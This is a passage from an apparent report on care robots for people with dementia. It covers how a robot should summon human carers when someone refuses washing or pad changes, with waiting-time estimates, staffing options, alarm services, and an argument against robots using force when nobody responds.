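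*Fall incidents unraveled*, a study of 26 filmed falls by three frail older people, reports a similar average. In 14 of the falls the person used a call alarm, and staff arrived after eight minutes on average. The wait ranged from two to 33 minutes, and the person on the floor could not have known how long it would be.

Much of the wait for a carer can pass before anyone acknowledges the call. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes* describes a pilot of an alert system in assisted living. At the start, staff took an average of 580 seconds to acknowledge an alert and 764 seconds to reach the resident, so more than three quarters of the delay came before the acknowledgement. By the end, the two figures had fallen to 350 and 500 seconds. The pilot only compared times before and after, so other changes in those communities may have helped.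 Still, the result suggests that a robot could save minutes by sending an alert that names the room to a device the carer carries, provided she is free to look at it.

Nurses' own estimates are shorter than the stopwatch times. In *Perspectives of staff nurses*, a survey in four American hospitals, nurses put their average response at night at 3.4 minutes. That may be right, since hospitals have more staff than care homes, but carers in a home would probably underestimate how long they would take to reach a robot.

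### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who hear many unimportant alarms to answer slowly or stop answering. Ali and Li describe how it developed where call systems rarely showed which calls were urgent. Most calls were not urgent, so nurses came to assume that the next one would not be either, and they learned to work without relying on the system. In one unit the staff had muted the console at the nurses' station, and in another somebody had covered it with a file. Many carers muted their pagers or left them behind. In 15 of the 201 timed calls, staff learned of the call only because the resident told them, often by going to the door and shouting.

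Ali and Li did not measure alarm fatigue separately from overwork. A nurse who walks past a lit call light may have stopped paying attention to the lights, or she may be hurrying to someone who has fallen. Anna would be left waiting either way, but better alarms help with the first problem, while only more staff help with the second.

On the earlier assumptions, about a third of the robots' eight calls a night would be false. Maria can't tell which ones are false until she arrives, so if they make her slower to respond, residents who really are refusing care will also wait longer.

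In *To Have One Extra Eye*, Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 staff at a Swedish nursing home about wall-mounted sensors that detect movement and send alarms to carers' phones. At first the staff set many alarms, and false ones were common. As they got to know each resident, they adjusted the settings and false alarms became rarer. Carers could also look at an anonymised picture of the room on their phones before deciding whether to go. With the previous floor sensors, a carer might have entered the same room ten times in an hour, which irritated the resident.

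A care home could adjust a robot's calls in the same way, as long as it doesn't change the threshold at which the robot stops touching someone. It could also give different events different sounds, so that carers can hear whether a resident is climbing out of bed or has refused a wash.

Ali and Li found another failure that a robot could easily repeat. In 20 of the 201 calls, a carer came in, cancelled the light and asked the resident to wait, and in about 3% of cases nobody came back. Once the light was off, the carer had no reminder. A robot's call should therefore stay open after Maria presses "accept" and close only when she has attended to Anna or set a time to return.

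### A waiting-time example

The figures above come from places with several carers on shift. For a carer alone at night, a simple model of a queue gives a rough estimate. Call the share of her time that jobs fill her load. Then

mean wait = load / (1 − load) × time per job

The first part of the formula is the average number of unfinished jobs ahead of a new call, including the one Maria is doing. Suppose other work fills 60% of her night and each job takes 15 minutes on average. Then the average number of jobs ahead is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the mean wait is 1.5 × 15, or about 23 minutes.

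If robots add eight calls over a ten-hour night, at 15 minutes each, Maria has two more hours of work and her load rises from 60% to 80%. A new call then has an average of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 jobs ahead of it, so the mean wait is 60 minutes. Maria has only a third more work, but the mean wait is nearly three times as long because she has half as much free time in which to catch up.

The formula assumes that:

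- jobs come up at random moments, independently of each other
- one carer does them in the order they arrive and never interrupts one for another
- job lengths vary a lot, with many short jobs and a few very long ones
- the load stays the same long enough for the queue to settle

None of these assumptions holds exactly. The one about job lengths makes the waits too long. *A three-step framework for capacity planning in a nursing home context* (Dieleman, Buitink and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average care task in a Dutch nursing home department took 14.4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 7.2. That average supports the 15 minutes, though the tasks were daytime ones. The lengths vary less than the formula assumes, however, and with that spread the waits fall to about 14 and 38 minutes. If Maria starts with an empty list, ten hours is also too short for a queue at 80% load to reach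 its long-run length, which lowers the average wait further. Bunched calls make the waits longer, and several refusals may arrive within minutes of each other if the home sends its robots out on a 3 a.m. round.

The 60% is my assumption, and it may be generous. The German carers gave care to about 40 residents a night. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours, and at 15 minutes it takes the whole night. A carer in a home like that has no time for eight more jobs. Some robot calls will also take longer than 15 minutes. On the earlier estimate, the real refusals alone take Maria about four hours. Together with her other work, they fill her night, and the queue grows until morning.

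Averages can also hide the worst waits. Moeke and Bekker (2020), in *Capacity planning in healthcare*, give the example of three residents who wait 19, four and one minutes, for an average of eight. They suggest that homes count the share of calls answered within a set time. *Care on demand in nursing homes* (2014), which analysed call-button records from a Belgian home, proposes that at least 80% of residents should get care within ten minutes. In the queue above, Maria reaches 54% of calls within ten minutes at 60% load and 30% at 80% load. To meet the Belgian target on her own, she would have to be free for roughly two thirds of the night.

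In practice Maria would not take the jobs in order. If she always went to the robot's calls as soon as she finished her current job, the mean wait for those calls would drop to 15 minutes, but the mean wait for everything else would rise to 75. A home should therefore rank the robot's calls by urgency rather than put every refusal first.

### Where the saved hours go

So far the example has counted the calls that robots add to Maria's night but not the work they do for her. Suppose a home has two floors, each with 50 residents and one carer with a load of 60%. Robots now make eight calls a night on each floor. They also do the pad changes and turning that used to take each carer four hours, close to the saving estimated earlier for Anna's home. This leaves each carer with two hours of her own work and two hours of calls.

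| What the home does | Load per carer | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| No robots, one carer on each floor | 60% | 23 minutes |
| Robots call but take no work off the carers | 80% | 60 minutes |
| Robots save four hours a floor, and both carers stay | 40% | 10 minutes |
| Robots save four hours a floor, and one carer covers both floors | 80% | 60 minutes |
| Robots save four hours a floor, and both carers answer calls from either floor | 40% | 3 minutes |

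The robots are the same in the last three rows. If the home keeps both carers, residents wait less than half as long as before the robots came. If it removes one, they wait nearly three times as long, and the remaining carer looks after 100 people. Even then, the home could truthfully report that its robots saved four hours of work on each floor.

Homes have a financial reason to remove the carer, since doing so saves wages. Buyers of night technology already calculate savings from replacing staff visits. Gothenburg estimated that sensors and cameras saved 71,000 Swedish kronor a year for each older person living at home, compared with nightly visits (Richardson, Ehn and colleagues, 2021, *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations and its effects on health*). The Japanese studies described earlier found that homes with robots employed more staff, but that was an average over whole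 homes and may not reflect the night shift. A home that buys robots that stop when a person refuses care should therefore commit to its night staffing in writing before they arrive, then spend a few months measuring how long residents wait for a carer before changing anything.

### A second carer

The fifth row of the table shows why a second person helps so much. Moeke and Bekker call this the pooling principle: when two groups share their carers, a busy spell in one often coincides with a quiet spell in the other. Sharing helps even when everyone is overstretched. If two carers at 80% load work separately, their residents each wait 60 minutes, but if either carer can answer any call, the wait falls to about 27 minutes. The formula leaves out the time carers take to use the stairs between floors, so the real gain is smaller.

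Pooled carers need a way to find each other. In the homes Ali and Li observed, staff had no system for reaching colleagues, and assistants ran across the unit looking for someone to help with a lift. The Swedish phones sent critical alarms to every carer on duty, and staff said it had become easier to see who was answering.

A carer on call from home is a weaker remedy. If she lives half an hour away, she can't shorten Anna's wait for a dry pad, but she can help on a night when two residents have fallen and four calls are open. That works only if the home decides beforehand when to ring her, such as when a call has been open for 30 minutes, so that Maria doesn't have to justify waking a colleague. The German survey suggests that most homes had no such arrangement. None of the studies here measures how on-call cover affects waiting times or the use of force. *The potential of patient-based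 nurse staffing*, a model for neonatal intensive care, offers a method of estimating how long patients wait for care at each staffing level and adding a nurse where the gain is largest.

### A nurse who decides by video

The carer who answers often has no nurse in the building to ask. In *Typology of Dementia-Specific Care Units*, a nationwide German survey, only 26.9% of units had a registered nurse continuously on the night shift. American federal rules require a registered nurse for only eight hours a day, according to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, though a licensed nurse of some kind must be there around the clock. Of 235 Japanese facilities in *Facility staffing associated with potentially avoidable hospitalizations in nursing home residents*, 5.5% had nurses or trained caregivers on the night shift.

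A nurse on a video link could fill part of this gap. Maria could show the nurse Anna's skin and describe how Anna guards her hip, and the nurse might tell her that the pad can wait until four. Maria would then have a second opinion and share the decision, which matters to a carer who fears being questioned in the morning. The nurse would have to answer within minutes. The Norwegian home nurses, who waited at least an hour for a doctor's reply, mostly had to manage without one.

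The nurse could also check each call before Maria walks to it. If she closed every false call correctly, and a third of the eight calls were false, Maria's load would fall from 80% to about 73% and the mean wait from 60 to 41 minutes. That would help, but the wait would still be almost twice as long as without robots, and the estimate assumes that the nurse never mistakes a real refusal for a false call. Calls would also have to queue for the nurse. One nurse for 20 homes would be cheap and usually available, but she would not know Anna.

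No published study appears to have tested an arrangement in which a nurse decides by video what to do when someone refuses personal care. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, hospital nurses said that psychiatric consultations mostly ended in a prescription, and that when drugs failed they had nothing else to try. A nurse advising by video may likewise find it easier to suggest a sedative than patience, so a home that sets up this service should record how often she advises medication.

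### Remote night supervision in the Nordic countries

Swedish and Norwegian care services have gone furthest in replacing night visits with sensors and cameras. Richardson and colleagues report that the number of Swedish municipalities using them in residential care rose from six in 2016 to 44 in 2020. They searched 11 databases and many other sources for studies comparing these systems with ordinary night care or no monitoring, and found five that met their criteria.

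Of the five studies, the two that measured injuries or dangerous events found no difference. Four looked at the burden on staff and families or the costs of care, and one of them reported that work had improved for 75% of employees. Quality of life and mood improved in one study each, and costs fell in one. All five had a high or critical risk of bias, and the two Norwegian studies were small, one with 20 employees and the other with nine older people. So finding no difference in injuries doesn't show that remote checks are as safe as visits. The systems monitored beds, rooms and doors, and nobody used them to decide what to do when a person refused care.

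Some trials left out people like Anna. *Active In-Database Processing to Support Ambient Assisted Living Systems* describes a project in Halmstad that put sensors in the homes of 15 older people for about two weeks. The project excluded anyone who had a dementia diagnosis or could not give informed consent.

Rönning and colleagues' interviews are more encouraging. Staff thought that residents slept better because carers no longer came in to check on minor things such as a leg hanging off the bed. Checking by phone could also prevent some contested tasks, since a carer who sees that Anna is asleep can leave the pad change for later. But the staff were describing their own workplace, only four of them had worked nights there, and the researchers interviewed no residents. At night, the system put all 32 flats into one group, so the staff on duty saw every alarm in the building.

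The system also created new ways to miss someone who needed help. A carer had to check in and out of each flat on her phone, and if she forgot to check out, that flat's alarm stayed off. Anna's robot could fail in the same way if Maria told it she was at the bedside and then ran to a fall next door.

### What a remote responder can judge about Anna

Someone looking at Anna's room on a screen at 3:05 can see whether she is in bed or trying to climb out, and whether the robot has let go of her. With sound, they can also hear whether she is still shouting. How soon somebody must go depends on this information. The Swedish carers used the pictures similarly. When one resident got up at night, they watched for her to come back from the bathroom, and went to her if she had not returned after three or four minutes.

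The picture can't show why Anna pushed. If her hip hurts only when someone turns her, it looks normal while she lies still. A remote responder can't feel that her hands are cold or her forehead hot, check her skin under a closed pad, or offer a warm cloth to see whether she takes it. If she has gone quiet, she may be comfortable or may have given up. The Swedish sensors also had blind spots. Staff lost sight of a man fiddling with his refrigerator, so somebody had to go and look for him.

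A sharper camera would show Anna's face and perhaps some signs of pain, but it would also film her half-undressed. The Swedish system avoided this by showing people as patches of colour or shades of grey, which is enough to tell whether someone is on the floor but far too little to judge distress. The home also cannot rely on Anna's agreement to a clearer picture, since staff said that residents with cognitive impairment may need to hear about the sensor again each time someone comes in.

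Even a poor picture is more useful to someone who knows the resident. The Swedish carers often went to a room because they knew that this resident needed help in the bathroom, while another would manage alone. An operator in a control centre who sees Anna sitting on the edge of her bed doesn't know her habits or history. Maria, seeing the same grey shape on her phone in a bathroom down the corridor, may know that Anna always sits like that before she lies down again, or that she fell from that position in March. Maria is probably the best remote responder the home has. She can decide from her phone whether to see Anna before or after the next resident, and decide about the pad when she gets there.

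## What should the robot do at home when nobody answers?

In the care home, Maria may be slow to reach Anna, but she is in the building. If Anna lives alone, the robot calls her daughter, who is 40 minutes away and may sleep through the call. If nobody answers, the robot's next step should depend on who else could come and how long Anna can safely wait.

### Relatives and visiting nurses

The robot would usually call a relative first, but carers have mixed views about these calls. In August 2026, Emmanuel Akinrintoyo and Nicole Salomons of Imperial College London reported on interviews with 14 people who look after or support people with dementia, four of them relatives (*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*). Ten wanted the robot to involve a carer in some situations, such as when the person was in danger or the robot was unsure.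 Six clearly preferred a direct alert. But seven thought that whether a system lasts depends on how much of it the carer can tolerate. One mental health practitioner said it would be much better if the robot got the person back to bed without disturbing the carer at all.

The interviews were about a robot that talks to people who have lost track of the time or place, not about refused washing or changing, and Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview anyone with dementia. Still, both wishes apply to Anna's daughter. If the robot wakes her three nights a week, she may start silencing her phone, and then every call will time out. So the family should agree beforehand which events may wake her. A refused pad change might wait until seven if Anna's skin is healthy, but the robot should wake her daughter immediately if Anna tries to climb out of bed.

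A robot can also make the nearest relative harder to reach. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, interviewed Brenda Marquis, whose husband, in New Hampshire, gets reminders from a Stretch robot. She used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him alone for long. Now she goes shopping herself and feels free to join a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him". This freedom is much of the reason to have such a robot, but it also makes her more likely to be out if something goes wrong.

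In its announcement of the robot's home tests, the University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026) claims that the robot also "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts, but doesn't explain how. For a reminder to drink water, that may just mean asking again. A robot that touches people would need a much stricter limit on how it gets them to comply.

Visiting nurses know the person, and some work at night. *District nurses' experiences with involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* (Moermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2023) describes district teams in eastern Belgium that cover all 24 hours, with several nurses sharing the care of each patient through an electronic record. But a nurse may not be able to come at 3 a.m. without notice. The Norwegian home nurses described earlier rarely had time to go back to a patient even on the same day.

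### Alarm centres

Telecare links alarm buttons and sensors in people's homes to a centre that answers around the clock, and some centres can send a mobile responder. TEC Quality's *TEC Response Services*, a British certification standard, sets a target for responders to arrive within 45 minutes of the decision to send someone in nine out of ten visits, and within 60 minutes in the rest. Gateshead Council's *Our Telecare Services Association (TSA) membership* gives one service's results for January 2022 to January 2023. Staff answered 97.6% of calls within a minute, and responders arrived after 24 and a half minutes on average, sooner than Anna's daughter could. The wait can be longer elsewhere, with British Red Cross' *Telecare response* giving one to two hours from the alert and Age UK's *Our incredible team of Responders* giving two hours only as an aim. None of these figures is for nights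 alone.

The responder who arrives may not be able to change a pad. Much of the work involves falls and illness. Stevenage Borough Council's *Care Connect performance report April 2024 March 2025* counts 148 attendances for falls and 271 for physical health problems. TEC Quality says that organisations providing personal care must register with a regulator, so a service that only helps people up after falls may not be allowed to change Anna's pad. TEC Quality also requires a procedure for visits where the person refuses to let the responder in. Anna might well refuse, since a stranger in her bedroom at 3:40 could frighten her more than the robot did.

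Robots would also add a lot of calls. Tunstall, which runs a large British alarm centre, says it handles more than two million calls a year from around 80,000 connections, or about 25 calls per connection. If Anna's robot did three tasks a night, with the refusal and error rates assumed earlier for the care home, it would make about 0.4 calls a night, or nearly 150 a year, six times as many as an ordinary connection. Even if her daughter answered most of them, the centre would still need to plan for them.

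Existing rules for alarm calls fit a refusal badly. Texas Health and Human Services' *5300, Ongoing Service Delivery* (2006) requires an alarm centre to treat every alarm as an emergency and contact a responder whenever it cannot reach the person. This is a good rule for someone who may have fallen, but Anna often doesn't answer when people speak to her, so her refusals would often send someone to her door. Her robot should therefore report that she refused a pad change, has not fallen and is lying covered in bed. The centre can then ring back, listen and decide whether anybody needs to go.

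### Operators who work through the robot

Some makers of home robots offer a remote responder, an employee who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a humanoid from the company 1X whose owners can schedule an "Expert" to guide it through chores it does not know. Owners can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, according to 1X's *NEO*. The company presents its own operators as a short-term measure, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. In August 2026, with delivery planned by December, 1X had still not specified which functions would work without a human (OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*).

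1X offers NEO for housework, not personal care. Its privacy rules would make its operators nearly useless for responding to a refusal. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, explains that an operator, called an Expert, can connect only at a time the owner has booked and after the owner lets them in by voice or phone. Nobody would know in advance to book an Expert for a refusal at 3 a.m., and Anna could not let one in. The company also promises to blur people in the video and lets owners close the bedroom or bathroom to the robot. These protections are sensible for laundry, but washing and changing happen mostly in those two rooms, and an operator who sees a blurred Anna can't tell whether she is in pain.

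Devanthro, a Munich company, designs its humanoid Robody for older people at home and expects to keep its operators. Its *Unveiling our latest Robody* calls the operator "an essential element and not just a temporary nuisance". Its *Care sector* promises that care staff can log in immediately when something happens and that relatives can take over the robot through a headset or laptop. These are the company's own claims, and it does not claim that Robody changes pads.

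Devanthro's EU-funded project, listed in the 2026 records of CORDIS, the EU's research database, would have Robody hand control back to a human when its software becomes too uncertain. It would set the limit on uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a program's past errors to keep its future error rate below a chosen level, as long as new situations resemble the old ones. The project still has to validate this handover. Even if it works well, it depends on the software's uncertainty, and a robot can be quite certain how to fasten a clean pad while Anna is pushing it away. The robot therefore needs a separate trigger that responds to her refusal.

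The company also plans to move from one operator per robot to one operator for many robots. If an operator watched 50 homes like Anna's, she would get about 20 calls a night. At 15 minutes each, those calls would fill half of a ten-hour night. The queue formula used for Maria then gives an average wait of 15 minutes for a new call. That is tolerable for someone lying safely in bed but much too long for someone stuck on the toilet.

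Remote control would also be dangerous if it let Anna's daughter put on a headset and finish the change with the robot's arms. The robot's stop would last only until she took over, and she would then be using force without being able to feel how hard she was pressing. After a refusal, a remote operator should be able to speak to Anna, lay a blanket over her and back the robot away, but the robot should not carry out commands to press on her or hold her.

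### How often families ask for involuntary care

The daughter's wish to finish the change would not be unusual. Belgian and Dutch researchers use the term "involuntary treatment" for care that a person resists or has not consented to. The term is broader than forced care because it also covers hiding pills, locking the front door and giving sedatives without consent.

*The use of involuntary treatment among older adults with cognitive impairment* (2018) used questionnaires filled in by district nurses about 1,194 people receiving nursing care at home in eastern Belgium. Of these people, 52% had received involuntary treatment, and in 73% of those cases it included non-consensual care, a category that covers forced washing. Relatives and other informal carers asked for involuntary treatment most often (71%), ahead of general practitioners (47%), and nurses usually carried it out (81%). *Involuntary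 Treatment in Dementia Care at Home* (Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues, 2020) combined surveys of 844 people with dementia and found involuntary treatment in 68% of the Belgian cases and 45% of the Dutch ones. People were more likely to receive it if they lived alone or their relatives were under more strain.

The surveys show how common the practice is but not how it comes about. *District nurses' experiences* (2023) describes 34 cases through interviews with 16 nurses, all chosen because they had recently given such care. Forced washing occurred in 24 of the cases. In 14 cases, the nurses had taken part in the decision, and they considered all 14 appropriate. When relatives had decided without them, the nurses often thought it was poor care and tried to negotiate a compromise. Usually the family insisted, and the nurse gave the care anyway and found this hard to bear. The interviewer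 worked for the nurses' employer, which may have made some of them more guarded.

*Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* describes how relatives gradually take over everyday decisions once they believe the person can no longer make them, and how they worry about dangers the person may not appreciate. *Implementation and effectiveness of an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment* (Ponstein, Erkens and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which informal carers applied involuntary treatment in 73.6% of cases and nurses in 57.9%.

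So at home, the robot's first call probably goes to the person most likely to ask for the care despite the refusal. This is another reason the maker should not offer the daughter a "carry on" setting. The Belgian nurses at least argued with families before giving in, whereas a robot would follow its settings. The link between strain and force also makes repeated night calls look risky. It doesn't prove that strain causes force, but a daughter who has lost three nights' sleep is likely to have less patience with a fourth refusal.

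### What to do when the time runs out

If nobody accepts the robot's call within, say, five minutes, it calls the next person on the list. If the daughter accepts but has not arrived by the time she gave, the robot calls her again and then the alarm centre, because she may have fallen asleep again or had an accident on the way.

How long the robot can keep waiting depends on the position the person is left in after refusing care. The times in the next table are rough judgements because studies of harm from waiting rarely report figures in minutes. A nurse who knows the person should replace these times with better estimates.

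| What the refusal leaves | How soon waiting does harm | What the robot does meanwhile | When it calls the next responder | When it calls emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skipped wash | After days, sooner if the skin is soiled | Leaves, and offers a warm cloth for face and hands the next day | By day, after two or three missed washes | Never for the wash alone |
| A wet pad | After some hours, sooner with diarrhoea or broken skin | Stays in sight, offers a dry blanket, asks again after an hour | At once if the skin is broken, otherwise after a second refusal | Only if the person seems ill or injured |
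| A missed dose | Within an hour for some medicines, after days for others | Reminds again within the period the prescriber allows | Before that period ends | If the prescriber's plan says so, or the person becomes ill |
| A half-dressed person | Within minutes if a sleeve traps an arm or the room is cold | Offers a blanket, turns up the heating, offers to free only the trapped arm | After five minutes | If the person falls or can't get warm |
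| A person on the toilet | Within minutes, because they may fall when they try to stand | Stays beside them, talks, offers an arm to hold | At once, several people together | If they fall or slump, or if nobody can come within half an hour |

If a person refuses a wash and no carer answers, the robot can leave and try again later, because the person is no worse off than before it came. It should not leave a woman on the toilet, because it has put her in a dangerous place. The robot should also wait a good while before retrying, since coming back every ten minutes would wear the person down.

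The robot can do a smaller part of the task when the person objects only to some of it. A man who pulls his arm out of a sleeve may still accept a blanket round his shoulders. The robot has to ask about the smaller part too, and it should choose one that leaves him safer. If it puts a clean shirt on him before taking off his trousers, a refusal halfway leaves him warmer than if it had undressed him completely first.

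The robot can nearly always fall back on keeping the person company, but the person may be refusing the robot itself. If so, it should move to the doorway, as long as it can still see a fall from there. TEC Quality has a useful rule for human responders who must leave before an ambulance or a relative arrives. They make the person as safe and comfortable as possible, and the alarm centre resumes checking for deterioration until the next person's arrival is confirmed. Anna's robot could share the checking with the centre, so that a human listens in from time to time.

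Emergency services are a poor response to a wet pad, because an ambulance crew might take Anna to hospital, where she would meet more strangers and still need changing. According to TEC Quality's *TEC Monitoring*, British alarm centres must have an agreed process for passing calls to emergency services and to the NHS's urgent community response teams. If a sore had started to bleed, one of these response teams would be more suitable than an ambulance.

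### Should the robot start if nobody can come?

The robot would avoid much of the difficulty if it began a task only when it could reach a responder. Before touching Anna, it would check that her daughter or the alarm centre was available, and if neither was, it would let her sleep. The rule is simple to check, and it would stop a family from relying on the robot alone.

A rule that the robot may start care only when it can reach a human carer would do the most harm to people who have the least help. Suppose a robot is due to change a woman's pad three times a night, and on one night in five it can't reach anybody. The rule would cancel about 219 changes a year. If she refuses one change in ten, she would have refused about 22 of these and accepted 197. For each unanswered refusal the rule prevents, she would spend about nine stretches of the night in a wet pad that she would have let the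 robot change. Someone with no relatives and no alarm service would get no pad changes from the robot at all.

An unanswered refusal of a pad change also does less harm than it first seems, provided the robot stops properly. Anna lies in a wet pad whether the robot never started or stopped when she pushed, though in the second case it has also woken her and perhaps frightened her. The rule would not prevent missed refusals either.

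If the robot lifts Anna onto the toilet and she then refuses to be lifted off, she is worse off than if it had left her in bed. Someone has to come within minutes, and at home at night nobody can. A better rule is for the robot to start a task only if a responder could arrive before the worst position it might leave her in does serious harm. Under this rule, the robot may change a pad with help an hour away and give reminders with no one on call, but it may not take her to the toilet unless someone is in the house.

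This version is kinder to people who live alone, but it still withholds help from them. A man with mental capacity might reasonably object that he would rather risk sitting on the toilet for an hour than wear a pad every night, and he can tell the robot when he wants to get up. If he understands the risk, the choice should be his. Anna can't weigh that risk, so the rule should still apply to her.

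TEC Quality handles a similar conflict by allowing response services in very rural areas even if they can't meet its arrival times. Auditors then expect written reasons for the slower times and a risk assessment. The same could apply to robots, so that someone who lives far from help gets an individual plan instead of being automatically refused service. The plan might include a paid responder, and the council, insurer or family supplying the robot would then have to count the responder as part of its price.

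### Anna alone at home

At 3:02 Anna pushes the robot's arm away when it tries to change her pad. By 3:04 she is on her back under her blanket, and the robot is calling her daughter, who is asleep and doesn't answer. At 3:09 it calls the alarm centre, which answers within a minute. The operator reads that Anna has refused a pad change, that her skin was healthy yesterday and that the pad has been wet for about an hour. She speaks to Anna through the robot and gets no reply, but hears steady breathing and decides not to send anyone yet.

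At four the robot starts again from the first question, with the operator listening. If Anna lets it fold back the blanket and doesn't pull away, it carries on, one step at a time. If she pushes again, the operator sends a responder who is registered to give personal care. In a service as fast as Gateshead's, the responder would probably arrive by half past four. With the British Red Cross's response times, the responder would arrive between five and six.

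Without an alarm service, the robot has no human to listen to Anna. It can still try once more at four, because no human heard her answer at 3:02 either, and she can refuse just as she did then. If she does, the robot should not try again that night. It then stays in sight and keeps calling her daughter at intervals. If her daughter sees the missed calls at 6:30 and sets out at once, Anna will have been wet for about five hours. Healthy skin will probably survive one such night, but not a long run of them. After the second such night, her daughter and a nurse should change the plan, perhaps by having a carer visit at 11 p.m. to change her or having someone sleep in the house.

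### May the robot carry on because nobody came?

The rule for stopping gives some support to continuing care despite a refusal. It weighs the harm of overriding the refusal (H) against the harm of the pause (S). A pause of a few minutes does almost no harm, but S grows for as long as nobody comes. If Anna has diarrhoea and an open sore, S may be greater than H by five o'clock, even though she is certainly refusing. The law might then allow carers at the bedside to restrain her briefly. If the robot can never do so, Anna could get an infection because her daughter's phone was on silent. An absolute ban would again do the most harm to people who have no one to call.

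Some people might even want to permit it. A woman in the early stages of dementia, who still has capacity, could decide that she would rather have a robot hold her arm for a minute than lie in her own faeces until morning. Forbidding her to arrange this seems disrespectful.

But the robot learns nothing new about Anna from a timeout. Her daughter's silence isn't evidence that Anna pushed by mistake or that her hip is less sore. The robot also can't estimate S well, because it can't see the skin under a closed pad or tell a sore hip from a broken one before it turns her. H is larger without a witness, since nobody would be there to let go if she stopped breathing properly or to comfort her afterwards. The rule for stopping compares only holding on with waiting, but the robot can also call for help. Before S becomes large, it can call the alarm centre, then an urgent community team and finally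 an ambulance, and one of these can usually reach her before force would be the lesser harm.

The effect on the people who buy and supply robots matters more than what happens on a single night. If a robot may use force once nobody has answered, then having nobody on call becomes the cheapest way to get every pad changed. Families who already ask nurses for forced washing could get it by leaving the phone unanswered, and no nurse would be there to object. An advance request from the woman with early dementia is harder to dismiss, but when she pushes the arm away three years later, she is frightened and may not remember agreeing. Her earlier wish is a good reason for a human to come and judge what to do, but a robot can't judge whether this is the situation she had in mind.

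The ban should cover the contested task but not the movements the robot needs to stop safely or to pull Anna away from a fire. Pulling her away would be equally justified if her daughter were in the next room. Neither exception covers changing the pad. If Anna's skin gets so bad that someone has to clean her against her will, two people who can see her face should do it, and the robot should keep calling until they arrive.
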